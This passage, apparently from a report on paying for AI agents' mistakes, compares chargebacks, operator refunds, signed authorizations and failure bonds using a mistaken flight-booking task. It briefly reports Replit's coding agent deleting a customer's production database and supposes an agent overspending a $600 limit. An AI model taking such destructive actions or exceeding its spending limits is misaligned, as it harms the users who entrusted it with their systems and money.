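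The study's data can't show what share of agents' payments goes through escrow. In the study, 669 reviews on Base identified a particular payment, and 668 of those payments went through the same escrow contract, run by the Agent Commerce Protocol. But these reviews are only about 0.5% of all reviews on Base, and the escrow system itself generates this kind of record. The contract holds the client's money and either pays it to the provider or refunds it. As described in the study, it doesn't require a bond from the provider.

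### Chargebacks, refunds and signed authorizations

Most people who let an agent shop for them rely on older protections. If they pay by card, they can ask the card issuer for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the seller. This works well if the seller never delivers or charges the wrong amount, but less well if the agent made the mistake. An airline that sold exactly the ticket the agent ordered has a good defense, and a user who gave the agent their card may struggle to call the purchase unauthorized. Since the seller bears the loss, even a successful chargeback gives the agent's operator no direct reason to be more careful.

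The operator might offer a refund, but users often can't insist on one. Hua and colleagues note in their paper on verifiable agent insurance that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 terms for business customers capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. For a service that costs $20 a month, the same formula would cap liability at $240, less than the $810 loss from the wrong ticket in task B. They also describe how Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database. Replit's chief executive publicly promised a refund, but only as a gesture of goodwill.

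Signed authorizations record what the user allowed the agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this in two main ways. A user who is present approves a specific shopping cart, and a user who is away signs a more general instruction that limits what the agent may buy. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent works similarly, but shows the seller and the payment network only the details each needs. According to Hua and colleagues, neither system specifies who pays if the purchase goes wrong.

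The table compares these protections with a $250 failure bond in task B, assuming that the judge recognizes the failure.

| What goes wrong | Chargeback | Signed authorization | Failure bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent books nothing | No payment to reverse | Shows what the user asked for | Pays $250 |
| The seller takes $560 but issues no ticket | Can recover the $560 | Shows what the user ordered | Pays $250 |
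| The agent spends $700 despite a $600 limit | Uncertain | Shows that the agent exceeded the limit | Pays $250 |
| The agent buys a $560 ticket for the wrong date | Unlikely to succeed | Shows the mistake if the signed instruction included the date | Pays $250 of the $810 loss |

A signed authorization can also prevent some of these failures if the seller checks it before accepting the order. But it can hurt a user who approves a cart without noticing that the date is wrong, because the signature is then evidence for the seller. The bond adds the most when the agent books nothing, since there is no payment for the card issuer to reverse. When the seller keeps the money without issuing a ticket, the user may need both a chargeback to recover the $560 and the bond to cover the extra cost of a late replacement.
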